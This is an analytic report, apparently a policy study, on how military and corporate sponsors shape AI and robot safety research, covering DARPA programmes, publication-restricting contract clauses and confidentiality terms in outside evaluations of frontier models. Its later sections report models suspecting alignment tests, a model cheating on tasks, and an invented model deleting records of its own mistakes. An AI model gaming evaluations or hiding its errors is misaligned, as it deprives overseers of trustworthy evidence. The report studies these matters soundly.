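Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* reports that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. Participants preferred systems that gave explanations, and the explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. In a study by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, radiologists looked at examples chosen to explain how an algorithm diagnosed collapsed lungs. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition.

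Turek notes in a slide on this study that a collapsed lung is a common battlefield injury. The research would be just as useful in a civilian hospital, so the military justification may have changed little about it.

Turek also lists policymakers and regulators among the people who need explanations, but not the person the decision is about, such as someone an analyst reports as a suspect on a machine's advice. An explanation that helps the analyst may not help the suspect, who may never see it.

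### Scoring a weapon's ethics

Of the programmes in this section, DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) goes furthest beyond questions of reliability. It asks contractors to develop benchmarks rather than build weapons. They simulate military scenarios of increasing ethical difficulty and score how an autonomous weapon handles them. DARPA suggests assessing harm to civilians, proportionate force, no-strike lists and the ability to call off an attack. It also makes "adherence to the commander's intent" a key part of the programme.

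The benchmark should cover 80% of scenarios in the first phase and 95% in the second. Its repeatability should rise from 68% to 95%. In DARPA's example, a benchmark that gives the same scores in 30 of 50 slightly different versions of a scenario has a repeatability of 60%.

Neither number shows whether the scores are ethically right. DARPA's definition of repeatability refers to the "correct" level, but its example measures only whether the scores agree. A scenario counts as covered if the benchmark scores it "correctly, or without outputting an error". A benchmark that gave every weapon full marks could therefore meet both targets. Government evaluators and the programme's ethics advisers would surely notice such an obvious flaw, but they might miss a subtler bias that was just as consistent.

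The DARPA programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible" (DARPA, 2024). The University of New South Wales is the only university among the seven contractors, and its academics work with colleagues at Arizona State, as ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) reports.

### What a civilian sponsor would ask

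Civilian robot safety also covers people who never chose to use the robot, and effects that take years to appear. One of its concerns is *contestability*, the ability of someone affected by a machine's decision to challenge it.

| Civilian question | Closest DARPA work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Will the robot injure bystanders? | Obstacle tests in Assured Autonomy; civilian harm in ASIMOV | Injury rates over years of ordinary use |
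| How does it affect its users in the long run? | XAI's experiments on understanding and trust | Effects on habits, skills and relationships; SAFRON excludes research on human subjects |
| Can people contest its decisions? | XAI's explanations for operators and regulators | A way for the affected person to object |
| Should anyone build it? | ASIMOV's readiness scores, which could show that a weapon isn't ready | The option of rejecting that kind of weapon altogether |

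A hypothetical four-legged robot carries supplies across a busy site. In 1,000 trips, it delivers 990 of its 1,000 loads, passes 10,000 people and knocks one of them over. It misclassifies ten of them as objects. Five of those ten use wheelchairs, although only 100 of the 10,000 people do.

A military sponsor would want to know the robot's delivery rate (99%), whether an enemy could cause its mistake on purpose with a printed pattern, and whether it warned its operator that it was unsure. If the robot were armed, the sponsor would also need to know how often it confused civilians with soldiers. A company would measure injuries and legal claims per 1,000 trips and the cost of needless stops, and would ask whether a software update would fix the fault.

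A civilian public sponsor should break the errors down by who was affected. The robot misclassified 5% of wheelchair users and about 0.05% of everyone else, a hundredfold difference that can't be seen in the overall rate of 0.1%. The sponsor should also find out whether an injured person can get the robot's recording and challenge the operator's account, whether people have started to avoid the site, and whether a trolley would have done the job.

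The choice of measure would change how the robot behaves. Suppose engineers make it stop whenever it is unsure, cutting mistakes from ten to two but deliveries from 990 to 900. A hospital would probably accept that trade-off. A company might too, if injuries cost it more than late deliveries. An army supplying soldiers under fire could reasonably refuse, since late ammunition can also get soldiers killed. A university team that tuned the robot for the army would publish a method poorly suited to a hospital, even if every result in the paper was correct.

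### Did DARPA change what academics study?

Explainable AI is the best place to look for an effect of military funding, because DARPA's programme was prominent and the field grew quickly around it. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to 2004 and cites an earlier review for the claim that the term became popular after DARPA published on the subject. The survey also mentions another possible cause, the debate over whether people have a "right of explanation" for decisions machines make about them.

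The growth in explainable AI research doesn't fit the timing of DARPA's grants very well. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) found five relevant papers from 2014, three from 2015 and a steady rise from 2016, but the funded teams didn't start work until May 2017. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) also dates one of the field's biggest bursts of growth outside computer science to 2016. DARPA's call for proposals that year may have drawn in some researchers early, but they would have had little time to publish. DARPA also based its strategies on research that already looked promising, so it was partly following academics.

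Some of the growth in explainable AI research may be relabelling of existing work. *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field* found that about a third of contributions came from researchers in fuzzy logic, an older branch of AI that reasons with degrees of truth. The label may be justified, but these researchers didn't need DARPA's money to start the work.

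DARPA's most distinctive demand was that researchers test explanations on people, a practice that seems not to have spread. The title of *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) gives its main finding. *Position* (2026) examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 77% proposed new methods. Once the programme ended, researchers had little reason to keep paying for experiments on people. The share of papers that test explanations on people might have been lower without DARPA, but its small size is still evidence that a prominent military programme can fund a practice for four years without making it normal.

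None of this establishes how much DARPA changed the field. Comparing teams that won XAI funding with teams that narrowly missed it would help, but a convincing study would also need to include a survey of how researchers feel about military funding, including those who didn't apply. Surveying only grant holders would miss any roboticists who refuse to apply because they worry about weapons. Their absence would leave the funded groups with fewer people inclined to ask whether a system should exist.

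### How much money is involved

Nobody can say precisely how much the US military spends on AI research, let alone on AI safety. In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) searched the armed services' and DARPA's budget documents for AI keywords and added up the spending for 2018 to 2020 in three ways.

| AI research budget, 2018–2020, $ billion | DARPA | DARPA and the armed services |
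|---|---|---|
| Only the smallest budget items that mention AI | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| Whole programmes whose descriptions mention AI | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| Those programmes, plus AI projects and items found elsewhere | 4.2 | 11.6 |

The first method misses projects without a cost breakdown. The second includes much unrelated science and leaves out AI work inside other programmes. For example, an air force programme for university research, with a budget of $1.15 billion over seven years, counts as AI because its description mentions AI, although none of its six components mentions it. The two totals of $5.9 billion agree only by coincidence, since the methods give very different figures for each service.

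Konaev and colleagues also found that only 11 of the 287 AI items mentioned the word "trust". This count undercounts safety work, because an item could describe the same research as assurance or robustness, but it suggests that programmes like XAI were a small part of military AI research. The figures don't separate universities from companies, so they can't show how much funding academics received.

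### Narrower safety or neglected safety?

These programmes could be read as showing that military funding narrows safety to reliability in use. DARPA's definitions of trust and assurance support this reading, and researchers in any of the five programmes would find it hard to conclude that nobody should build a certain kind of machine. Students who learn robot safety on such projects may come to see injury rates among wheelchair users, or a bystander's right to object, as outside their field.

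The other reading is that DARPA paid for work that companies had neglected. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to leave mathematical guarantees of safety to others, and Assured Autonomy funded research on such guarantees. XAI paid for experiments involving thousands of people, while researchers in AI safety and ethics told Bo and colleagues that they often couldn't afford human participants. GARD's teams publicly released their testing software and data. DARPA (2021) describes a Google Research collection of deliberately flawed defences that newcomers could practise breaking. Defence money also paid for the study that found few human tests in explainable AI.

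The evidence for the second reading is better, because the tools and experiments exist and civilians can use them. Military money would have narrowed the field only if it had drawn researchers away from civilian questions, and there is little sign that it did. A specialist in mathematical proof who turned down Assured Autonomy would probably have written proofs about some other machine rather than studied civilian questions by interviewing bystanders. Those questions need their own sponsors, and DARPA's programmes would leave them short of researchers only if those sponsors offered money and could not find anyone to take it.

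## Clauses that delay or forbid publication

A sponsor can let academics choose their research questions and still control whether the results are published. A *publication restriction* is a contract term that lets a sponsor delay, edit, approve or forbid publication. Such terms matter a lot in safety research, because withholding a result can leave people unaware of a danger. Most of the evidence about them comes from US defence contracts in the 2000s and from surveys of scientists and companies, none of which is specific to AI.

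### Six kinds of clause

If a robotics professor discovers that her sponsor's warehouse robot can't detect people lying on the floor, whether and when she can publish the finding depends on the contract her university signed. The table lists publication clauses from weakest to strongest.

| Clause | What the sponsor can do about her paper |
|---|---|
| Notice | See it before publication |
| Comment | Ask for changes, which she may refuse |
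| Delay for patents | Hold it back for a fixed time while lawyers file a patent application |
| Removal of confidential material | Make her cut the company's secrets, such as the design of the robot's camera |
| Approval | Stop it by withholding consent |
| Prohibition | Point to the contract, which already forbids publication |

A single contract can combine several of these clauses. The Daily Hampshire Gazette obtained 16 research agreements that the University of Massachusetts Amherst signed with companies between 2009 and 2019. The agreement with Solvay, a Belgian chemical company, gives the company at least 30 days' notice before the university discloses results. Solvay can then ask for 30 days to review the paper and another 30 to prepare a patent application, for a total of 90. Many of the university's other agreements also allow 90 days. The American Association of University Professors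 recommends a limit of 30 to 60 days.

Even a long delay does much less damage than a veto. Suppose universities run 100 tests of commercial robots a year, and 40 of them find a fault. If sponsors delay every unfavourable paper by 90 days, about ten are waiting at any one time, but all of them are eventually published. If sponsors instead block ten of those papers a year, only 30 of the 90 published tests report a fault, so the published fault rate is permanently 33% instead of 40%.

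A clause that only lets the government object to a paper can work like a stronger restriction in practice. *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008), a report by COGR and AAU, two associations of US research universities, says many universities fear that ignoring an objection would put their future funding at risk. One such clause, which the report reproduces from a federal grant, gives the government up to 60 days to review a manuscript and object.

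A confidentiality clause can cover far more than trade secrets. One State Department grant defined confidential information so broadly that it included any data "pertaining to an institution or organization". The grant also required the university to give 45 days' warning of findings that might harm the public or the agency. In 1991, in a case brought by Stanford, a federal court had ruled almost identical wording in a health department grant unconstitutional. The university with the State Department grant negotiated a change.

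### The exclusion for fundamental research

The main protection against these clauses for defence-funded research in the United States is NSDD-189, a presidential directive titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985). It defines *fundamental research* as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly". This definition is wider than the military's category of basic research. It depends on whether scientists normally publish the work, so a project with an obvious practical use can qualify.

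Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that needs secrecy must classify the work, and must consider whether to do so before making the award. This was meant to stop agencies from funding open research and later restricting it without classifying it.

Scientists had fought for this policy, and Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called the directive a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* was more cautious and found a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. The directive does allow other controls, since its last sentence makes an exception for restrictions that US statutes impose.

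Export controls are the most important of those statutes for universities. They restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those who work in American laboratories. A professor might therefore need a government licence to show a controlled design to a foreign doctoral student. Fundamental research is exempt. COGR explained in 2001 that this *fundamental research exclusion* allows a university to do such work without restrictions on who takes part or who sees the results.

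A university can lose the exclusion by signing the wrong clause:

1. The exclusion applies because the researchers are free to publish.
2. The university accepts a term that lets the sponsor refuse publication.
3. The researchers are no longer free to publish, so the exclusion lapses, even if the sponsor never refuses anything.
4. The university has to check whether the technology is on a control list. If it is, the university must get licences for foreign members of the laboratory or keep them away from the work.

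The Commerce Department's export rules allow a sponsor a short review to protect patents or keep its confidential information out of a paper, but not a right of approval. COGR and AAU therefore slightly overstate the case when they say that any agreement to restrict publication "destroys" the exclusion. Much technology is not on any control list, so a university that loses the exclusion may not need any licences, but it has to check and bears the risk of getting it wrong.

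Universities have a practical reason to resist approval clauses, besides protecting academic freedom. Many AI laboratories depend on foreign doctoral students, and a clause that seems to affect only the final paper could bar some of those students from the project.

Other conditions may have the same effect. In 2007 the Department of Defense required winners of a fellowship for basic research, since renamed the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, to hold a secret-level security clearance. Although the research was meant to be unclassified, two universities concluded that the requirement could count as a national security control and that they could lose the exclusion as a result.

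### From a company's contract to a university laboratory

The approval clause that universities complain about most is 252.204-7000 in the Department of Defense's contracting rules. It forbids a contractor to release any unclassified information about the contract to outsiders without written approval from the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government. The contractor must also put a similar term in every subcontract, which is how the restriction usually reaches universities.

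Say the army hires a company to build a supply robot, and the company pays a university to write the software that detects obstacles. The clause then works like this:

1. The company copies the restriction into the university's subcontract.
2. When the researchers want to present a paper, they send the company a request that identifies the information, where they want to release it and why.
3. The company forwards the request to the army's contracting officer at least ten business days before the planned release.
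4. The officer approves the release or doesn't. The clause sets no deadline for an answer.

The army may have no objection to a paper on obstacle detection. But the university has no contract with the army, so it can't easily argue its case, and the company loses nothing if the paper comes out late.

In August 2013 the Department of Defense (2013) added an exception for fundamental research to the clause. Textron Systems' *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement*, which follows the clause's 2016 version, lists the conditions for the exception. The project must involve no "covered defense information", a category of sensitive but unclassified material. The government must work out the project's scope with both the contractor and whoever does the research, and an official must then determine in writing that the project is fundamental research. The university's best chance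 of getting this determination is to persuade the company to request it before the university signs.

A sponsor may add publication requirements even after a university has negotiated acceptable subcontract terms. COGR and AAU describe a university that had agreed such terms with an information company working for DARPA. A year into the work, the company announced that DARPA wanted every publication to carry a warning that it might contain export-controlled information. Neither that university's subcontract nor that of a second university on the project mentioned the warning. Both universities protested that their part of the research was fundamental and asked DARPA to say so in the main contract. They were still waiting when COGR and AAU published their report.

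DARPA also had its own approval clause, which forbade publication without written consent but exempted papers from "unclassified contracted fundamental research". The university had to judge whether its project qualified. Universities in the COGR and AAU survey disagreed about whether the clause was a problem. They thought this often depended on whether the project was funded with basic or applied research money, which the paperwork seldom showed.

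### What twenty universities reported

COGR and AAU twice asked the same 20 universities, including MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, to record restrictive clauses in federal awards and subcontracts for about six months. The universities recorded 138 clauses in 2003–04 and 180 in the second half of 2007.

Defence accounted for 96 of the first 138 restrictive clauses. Of these, 19 came directly from the Department of Defense and 77 through companies with defence contracts. In 2007, 118 of the 180 clauses came from defence, 88 of them through companies. Some companies probably pass on every term in their own contract because that is easier than working out which ones a university needs. COGR and AAU also suspect that contracting officers, who change jobs often and vary widely in their knowledge of the rules, add restrictions to be safe.

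Although the number of reported clauses rose from 138 to 180, those that restricted publication fell from 105 to 91. The growth was in clauses about export controls and other limits on access to information, which the universities had hardly reported the first time. Some of this growth may reflect a better reporting form and more alert administrators. More worryingly, restrictions had spread from contracts to grants, which are supposed to support the recipient's own project.

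In the first survey, universities refused 15 awards because of these clauses. They accepted 29 restrictions on publication and 10 on foreign researchers when they couldn't get them changed. COGR and AAU don't give a full breakdown of the other 84, but say that many ended with alternative wording.

| Clauses reported in 2007 | Total | Accepted unchanged | Negotiated new wording | Refused the award | Still pending, May 2008 |
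|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 7000 | 44 | 11 | 20 | 6 | 7 |
| Other limits on publication | 47 | 9 | 25 | 1 | 12 |
| Limits on foreign researchers | 26 | 4 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Export controls | 26 | 4 | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Other limits on access | 37 | 10 | 14 | 1 | 12 |
| All | 180 | 38 | 84 | 16 | 42 |

In the resolved cases, universities negotiated new wording for 61% of the clauses, accepted 28% unchanged and refused the award because of 12%. New wording didn't always remove the restriction. Universities that agreed to some limits often had to draw up a plan for controlling access to the work, and a few projects excluded all graduate students.

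Negotiations took 67 days on average. A delay that long can harm a doctoral student whose salary depends on the award, and COGR and AAU say such delays can hold up theses. The university may therefore lose the student even if it gets the terms it wanted.

Three of the 20 universities accepted clause 7000 unchanged, in 11 cases altogether, and all three had secure facilities for restricted work. If the 20 are typical, secrecy in defence-funded research is concentrated in a few institutions that have chosen to allow it.

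Neither survey shows how common restrictions are, because COGR and AAU did not count all the awards the universities received. If each award had no more than one clause, 180 clauses would affect 9% of 2,000 awards or 0.9% of 20,000. One award could also contain several clauses, and 30 of the 2007 entries came from proposals that had not yet become awards.

Universities also reported unevenly. Maryland listed 33 clauses in 2007, while Carnegie Mellon, which does a great deal of defence research, listed two and Texas A&M listed none. Some universities may have left out clauses they considered acceptable. The surveys are much better evidence of how restrictions reach universities and how universities respond than of how many projects the restrictions affect.

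Universities still handle these clauses case by case. CU Boulder's *Restricted, Proprietary and Classified Research* says that the contracts office will first try to negotiate a restriction away. If that fails, a researcher who still wants the money must give a "clear and compelling justification" and a plan to protect any students, postdoctoral researchers or staff without tenure. They need publications to get their next job, so a publication ban would hurt them much more than it would hurt the professor who accepted the restriction.

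### The rules in 2026

Both surveys predate the main reforms. In June 2008, a month before the second report came out, the Pentagon told officials in a memorandum not to restrict contracted fundamental research except in rare cases that senior leaders had approved. AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted* reproduces the memorandum. Another memorandum followed in 2010, and the exception in 2013. These changes should have made clause 7000 easier to remove, but only a new count of clauses would show whether they did.

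The department is rewriting its contracting rules. According to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026), it has told its officers to use the new version of each part immediately and will hold the formal public consultation afterwards. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 4* (2026) has replaced Part 204 for contracting officers since 17 February. In May, the version in the official code, *Part 204* (2026), still contained the section telling officers when to use clause 7000. A university therefore can't rely on the code to learn what an officer will ask for, and has to read each contract.

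Another new part deals with covered defence information, which can disqualify a project from the fundamental research exception. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) counts information that a contractor develops during the work as covered if laws or government policies control its release. Its examples of technical information include research data and source code. Code that a university writes for a military robot could therefore become covered information even if the army supplied nothing secret. Information lawfully available to the public doesn't count as controlled technical information, so a team that builds on published methods and open data faces less risk of disqualification.

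A university that handles covered information must protect its computers to a federal standard and report any cyber incident within 72 hours. In November 2025 the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025) added certification levels for this security to defence contracts. The Department of War suspended the second phase of the certification scheme in July 2026, four months before it was due to begin, but kept the security standard and allowed contractors to assess themselves. The suspension should make restricted work somewhat cheaper for universities to take on, but it gives researchers no new right to publish.

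### Company sponsors

Contracts between companies and universities are usually private, so most of the evidence comes from asking the people involved. *Delay and secrecy*, a 2011 working paper by Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole, used an online survey of German researchers at universities and public research institutes. Of the 1,060 people in the sample, 856 had outside funding and 341 had some from industry. The survey covered whether outside funding had led to a delay in publishing or to a partial or complete ban on it.

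Among researchers with industry funding, 41% reported a partial or complete ban on publication, compared with 7% of those funded only by other outside sponsors. Delays without a ban were about equally common, at 9% and 7%.

| Share reporting a partial or complete ban | With industry money | With only other outside money |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with outside funding | 41% | 7% |
| At universities | 31% | 7% |
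| In engineering | 60% | 31% |
| Outside engineering | 30% | 5% |

The figure for university researchers is the most relevant here, and it is noticeably lower than the overall 41%, which includes staff of the Fraunhofer Society, a network of applied research institutes. About 30 of the 40 Fraunhofer staff with industry money reported a ban. Engineers reported a lot of secrecy whoever funded them, but in every group, researchers with industry money reported more.

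These percentages count researchers rather than projects, and one restricted project is enough to put a researcher in the secretive group. Someone with a partial ban on one of ten company projects counts the same as someone who can publish nothing. The survey also asked about all outside sponsors together, so a researcher with industry funding may have reported a ban that another sponsor imposed.

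Czarnitzki and colleagues then estimated how the risk changes with industry's share of outside funding, controlling for budget size, field, type of institution and several other factors. A rise of 10 percentage points in that share increased a typical researcher's chance of a delay or ban by 4.4 points, from 25.3% to 29.7%. Group leaders and people who published a lot faced fewer restrictions. Czarnitzki and colleagues think such researchers care more about publishing and have more bargaining power, which seems right.

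It is harder to show that funding causes secrecy. Researchers who don't mind secrecy may be more willing to take a company's money, and some may do applied work that they would have kept quiet about anyway. Czarnitzki and colleagues tried to correct for this with a *selection model*, which predicts who gets outside funding and then adjusts the estimate for how those people differ from everyone else. The model needs something that affects whether a researcher gets funding but has no separate effect on secrecy, and they chose age and gender for this.

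Czarnitzki and colleagues used researchers' age and gender to isolate the effect of funding on secrecy, but neither is convincing for this purpose. Gender didn't predict funding in their results, so the estimate depended on age. Age could easily affect secrecy directly, because an older professor with a secure job is freer to wait to publish, or to turn down a contract that forbids publication. The paper cites a study in which older researchers shared less of the information that others asked for. Czarnitzki and colleagues defend their choice by noting that age and gender had no significant effect on restrictions once they had accounted for other factors, but a small effect could go undetected in a sample of this size.

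A more basic problem is that the correction adjusts for who gets any outside funding, while the concern is who gets industry funding. A researcher who prefers secret applied work and chooses a company over a public agency has outside funding either way, so the model does not account for that choice.

Czarnitzki and colleagues ran another test that addresses industry's share directly. It used researchers' gender and how transparent they thought the reviewing of European Union grant proposals was, on the assumption that people who distrust public reviewers turn to companies. These two variables predicted industry's share only weakly. The usual measure of their strength was 5.3, and economists generally want at least 10. The estimated effect of industry money more than doubled in this test and had the expected sign, but it was too imprecise to show how large the effect is.

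Czarnitzki and colleagues published a revised version in a journal in 2015, with the same conclusion. Their summary of it, *Does industry sponsorship restrict the disclosure of academic research?* (Oxford University Press), repeats the comparison of 41% with 7% but not the 4.4-point estimate. It reports that taking any industry money more than doubled the expected probability of both delay and secrecy, and that relying heavily on companies raised both further, with a larger increase for secrecy. These results are safer to quote than the 4.4-point estimate, though they share the survey's weaknesses.

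Older surveys, which the working paper summarises, suggest that the restrictions are real and not just a German peculiarity.

- In a 1996 survey of 210 life science companies, 58% said they typically required academics to keep results confidential for more than six months.
- A 1998 study of American research centres that universities ran with industry found that 53% let companies delay publication and 35% let them delete information from papers.
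- Among 130 French public laboratories, 55% allowed contract terms that delayed publication and 53% allowed terms that suppressed information (2006).
- In a 2007 survey of 112 companies that license university inventions, 90% of the contracts with universities included a delay clause.

Most of these figures show how often restrictions are allowed, not how often they are used. A centre that lets companies delete information may see it happen once in ten years. The German survey is more useful here because respondents reported what had happened to their publications. One of the older studies also found that biomedical researchers with industry funding were no less likely than others to share research materials when colleagues asked.

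### Inventions in California

A study of University of California inventions is sometimes cited as evidence that company money doesn't restrict academic research. Brian Wright of Berkeley and his colleagues examined 12,516 inventions from nine campuses and three national laboratories between 1990 and 2005, nearly 1,500 of which had some company funding. Campus Technology's *Corporate-Sponsored Research Just as Accessible as Government Research* reports that the university licensed 74% of the company-sponsored inventions exclusively, compared with 76% of those with only public funding. About half of the exclusive licences for company-sponsored inventions seem to have gone to firms other than the sponsor. Later patents cited company-sponsored inventions an average of 12.8 times each, compared with 5.6 times for federally sponsored ones.

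This is good evidence that sponsors don't keep exclusive control of everything they fund, but the study measured who could use an invention, not who could publish a paper. An exclusive licence gives one firm the right to sell an invention without stopping the inventor from describing it in a journal, and a patent is itself a public document. The California and German findings can both be right, because a company might delay a paper until it has filed a patent application, then allow another firm to license the invention.

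Wright and his colleagues point out that the University of California has more bargaining power than most universities. They also warn that industries such as tobacco and pharmaceuticals have suppressed unfavourable research. Their data couldn't have revealed such suppression because they cover inventions, and a professor who finds that a warehouse robot fails to detect people on the floor hasn't invented anything, even though her result could embarrass the robot's maker.

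### How far this carries over to AI

Restrictions on academic AI research are hard to count because it is hard to tell which contracts concern AI. The German survey has no separate category for computing, and the university associations didn't sort their clauses by subject. When the Gazette asked for UMass Amherst's agreement with IBM, the university blacked out even the field of research. It also released 11 orders from the defence company Raytheon, worth almost $1.5 million, with whole pages about the work blacked out.

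Defence-funded AI safety research can be open, as it was in GARD, DARPA's programme on attacks that fool AI models. The university associations' surveys suggest that the risk of publication restrictions is greater when a university works for a defence company on part of a larger system. A team that studies how robots fail in general can probably publish its results, but one that tests a robot a contractor is about to deliver may well need permission.

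Patent delays should matter less in AI safety than in medicine, because many safety findings are not patentable. They can still do harm, because AI researchers usually post papers online as soon as they finish them and companies replace their models quickly. A paper held for 90 days may describe a model that few people still use. But a short delay can also protect the public. Computer security researchers commonly give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it, and it makes sense to do the same for a method of getting round a model's safeguards.

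Control over software is likely to be a bigger problem. COGR and AAU describe a case in which NASA wanted a university to hand over ownership of the software that was the main product of a contract. The researchers could then have published a paper but not the program behind it. COGR and AAU note that the university might also have lost the fundamental research exclusion, since the results would not count as normally publishable without the software. In AI, the code, training data and model are often the result itself, and other researchers can do little to check a safety claim without them.

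Clauses that protect confidential material could also delay or prevent publication. If a company lets academics examine an unreleased model, almost everything they learn may count as the company's confidential information. AI companies set terms of this kind for outsiders who test their models. A ban would hide more if nobody else could do the same test. If one team can't publish a fault in an open-weight model, another team can download the model and find it. But a fault in a robot that only the sponsor's contractors may examine could stay hidden until it injures someone.

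## Confidentiality terms in evaluations of AI models

A fault in an unreleased AI model can stay hidden in the same way, because only people approved by the developer can examine the model, and they sign contracts first. Many work for specialist organisations outside universities, such as METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their evaluators. A university team that wanted the same access would probably face similar terms.

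### What testers need from the developer

Testing a model before release lets the developer fix faults before the public uses it. Some companies keep models for internal use only, and outsiders can learn about these models only with those companies' help.

Evaluators who want to know what a model can do also need a version without safeguards. If a model refuses to tell a biologist how to make a virus more infectious, the refusal shows that the safeguard worked, but not whether the model could have answered, which will matter if somebody bypasses the safeguard. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company has therefore given some testers "helpful-only" models, which answer any request. Where testers needed it, OpenAI also agreed not to retain their data, which helps keep their questions out of later training.

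Testers may also need a model's reasoning records, the text it writes while working on a problem. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo suggested to GPT-5.5 that high scores might cause OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, so it did not seem to be hiding its abilities. However, in 52% of these samples, and none of the comparison samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test. A tester who saw only the answers would have reported a more reassuring result than the evidence supports.

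Outsiders cannot run some tests even when they have access to the model. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it for biological or computer attacks. Few organisations apart from the large AI companies have the equipment and skills to do this retraining, so OpenAI did it itself and asked outside experts, who could not run the experiment, to criticise the method. It changed the final procedure on their advice and published its reasons for rejecting their other suggestions.

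### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The excerpts use different names for the parties, so they probably come from more than one kind of contract, and a particular tester may not have agreed to all the quoted terms.

- *Approval.* Testers may use their work in non-commercial research publications, but must first submit each publication to OpenAI and get its approval in writing.
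- *Unreleased models.* Anything a tester creates or discovers by using an unreleased model is confidential. A model counts as unreleased if the public still can't use it on the date when the tester proposes to publish.
- *The work and the contract.* The tester's own work product is confidential, and so are the terms of the agreement.
- *Time limit.* In one excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets.
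- *Exceptions.* The same excerpt exempts research publications that OpenAI has approved or that report results from a public version of its technology. It also exempts information that was already public, that the tester had beforehand or got legitimately from someone else, or that colleagues with no access worked out independently.

As with defence contracts, a US university that accepts an approval clause could lose its export-control exemption, so universities have a practical reason to leave this kind of testing to others.

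The contract's definition of an unreleased model includes "versions and snapshots". OpenAI gives testers early versions of a model, which often differ from the one it eventually sells and which the public cannot use even after the launch. Read literally, the contract keeps findings about an early version confidential even when the finished model is on sale, unless OpenAI permits their release.

Because the agreement is confidential, a tester can't simply publish it alongside the results, which makes it hard for readers to judge how free the tester was. The public knows these clauses only because OpenAI chose to publish them.

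OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. It says that no payment depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but testers who hope to examine the next model still have a reason not to annoy OpenAI. The company can also invite back the testers whose methods it prefers, which would select for those methods even if every contract were fair.

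### A fault in a version that nobody releases

In an invented example, a tester examines version A of a model in March 2026 and finds that it deletes records of its own mistakes. OpenAI never releases version A, but retrains the model and releases version B in May. For the table, the tester's contract is assumed to contain all the published terms.

| Date | What she may publish about version A | What she may publish about version B |
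|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Nothing without OpenAI's written approval | Nothing, since it doesn't exist yet |
| May 2026 | Still nothing without approval, because version A remains unreleased | Results from the public version are no longer confidential |
| March 2028 | The fault is no longer confidential, unless it involves a trade secret | The same as before |

The approval clause makes her position worse than it appears from the table. The published excerpt contains no time limit for the clause, so OpenAI could argue that she needs approval for any paper that uses her contracted work, even after the information is no longer confidential.

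If version B has the same fault, she or anyone else can demonstrate it on the public model. If version B passes the test, she can ask to report that, and readers may never learn that version A failed. Users of version B have not obviously lost anything, but researchers have lost evidence that this way of training can produce a model that hides what it has done. They might also want to check whether the retraining removed the habit or only taught the model to avoid getting caught by that test. By March 2028 OpenAI would probably have replaced version B several times.

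OpenAI might well approve the paper. It points to three reports that testers published after its review: one each by METR and the security company Irregular on GPT-5, and one by Apollo on OpenAI's earlier model o1. It doesn't say how many reports it refused or asked testers to change, so these examples show only that publication is possible.

### OpenAI's reasons and its advice to testers

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and to make sure they are accurate. Some secrecy is easy to defend. A report shouldn't include a working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon, and a company can reasonably keep its training methods from competitors. The accuracy argument is weaker, because a right to comment would catch mistakes just as well. Testers will normally accept a good correction, and a tester who disagrees with one can print the company's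 objection beside the finding.

In May 2026 OpenAI published advice that evaluation reports should state what claim the test supports, what the tasks were, which system the evaluators tested, how much computing they used, how they drew out the model's abilities and how they checked that the result was valid. These details can change a conclusion. When the UK AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) instead of 10 million in a test of hacking skills, performance improved by up to 59%. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about six hours after human reviewers found that the model had cheated in some of its successful runs.

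OpenAI's advice makes all these disclosures subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns". A company could therefore endorse the advice and still refuse to let a tester reveal the computing budget, and readers could not tell whether a poor result came from a weak model or a weak test. None of the recommended items covers who paid the evaluator or who had to approve the report, though a report could easily state both in a sentence.

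The company also asks capability testers to run at least a basic version of each test through Codex, its own coding agent, since a bare interface can understate what users will be able to do. This is sensible technical advice, but following it also tends to raise scores, which can make a model look both more dangerous and more worth buying.

### FrontierMath

Publication terms can affect a test even when the evaluator is free to report every score. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed and signed agreements to keep the problems secret. OpenAI had paid for the work, but the announcement didn't mention this. On 20 December OpenAI presented its new model o3, which it said had solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support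 only after that presentation.

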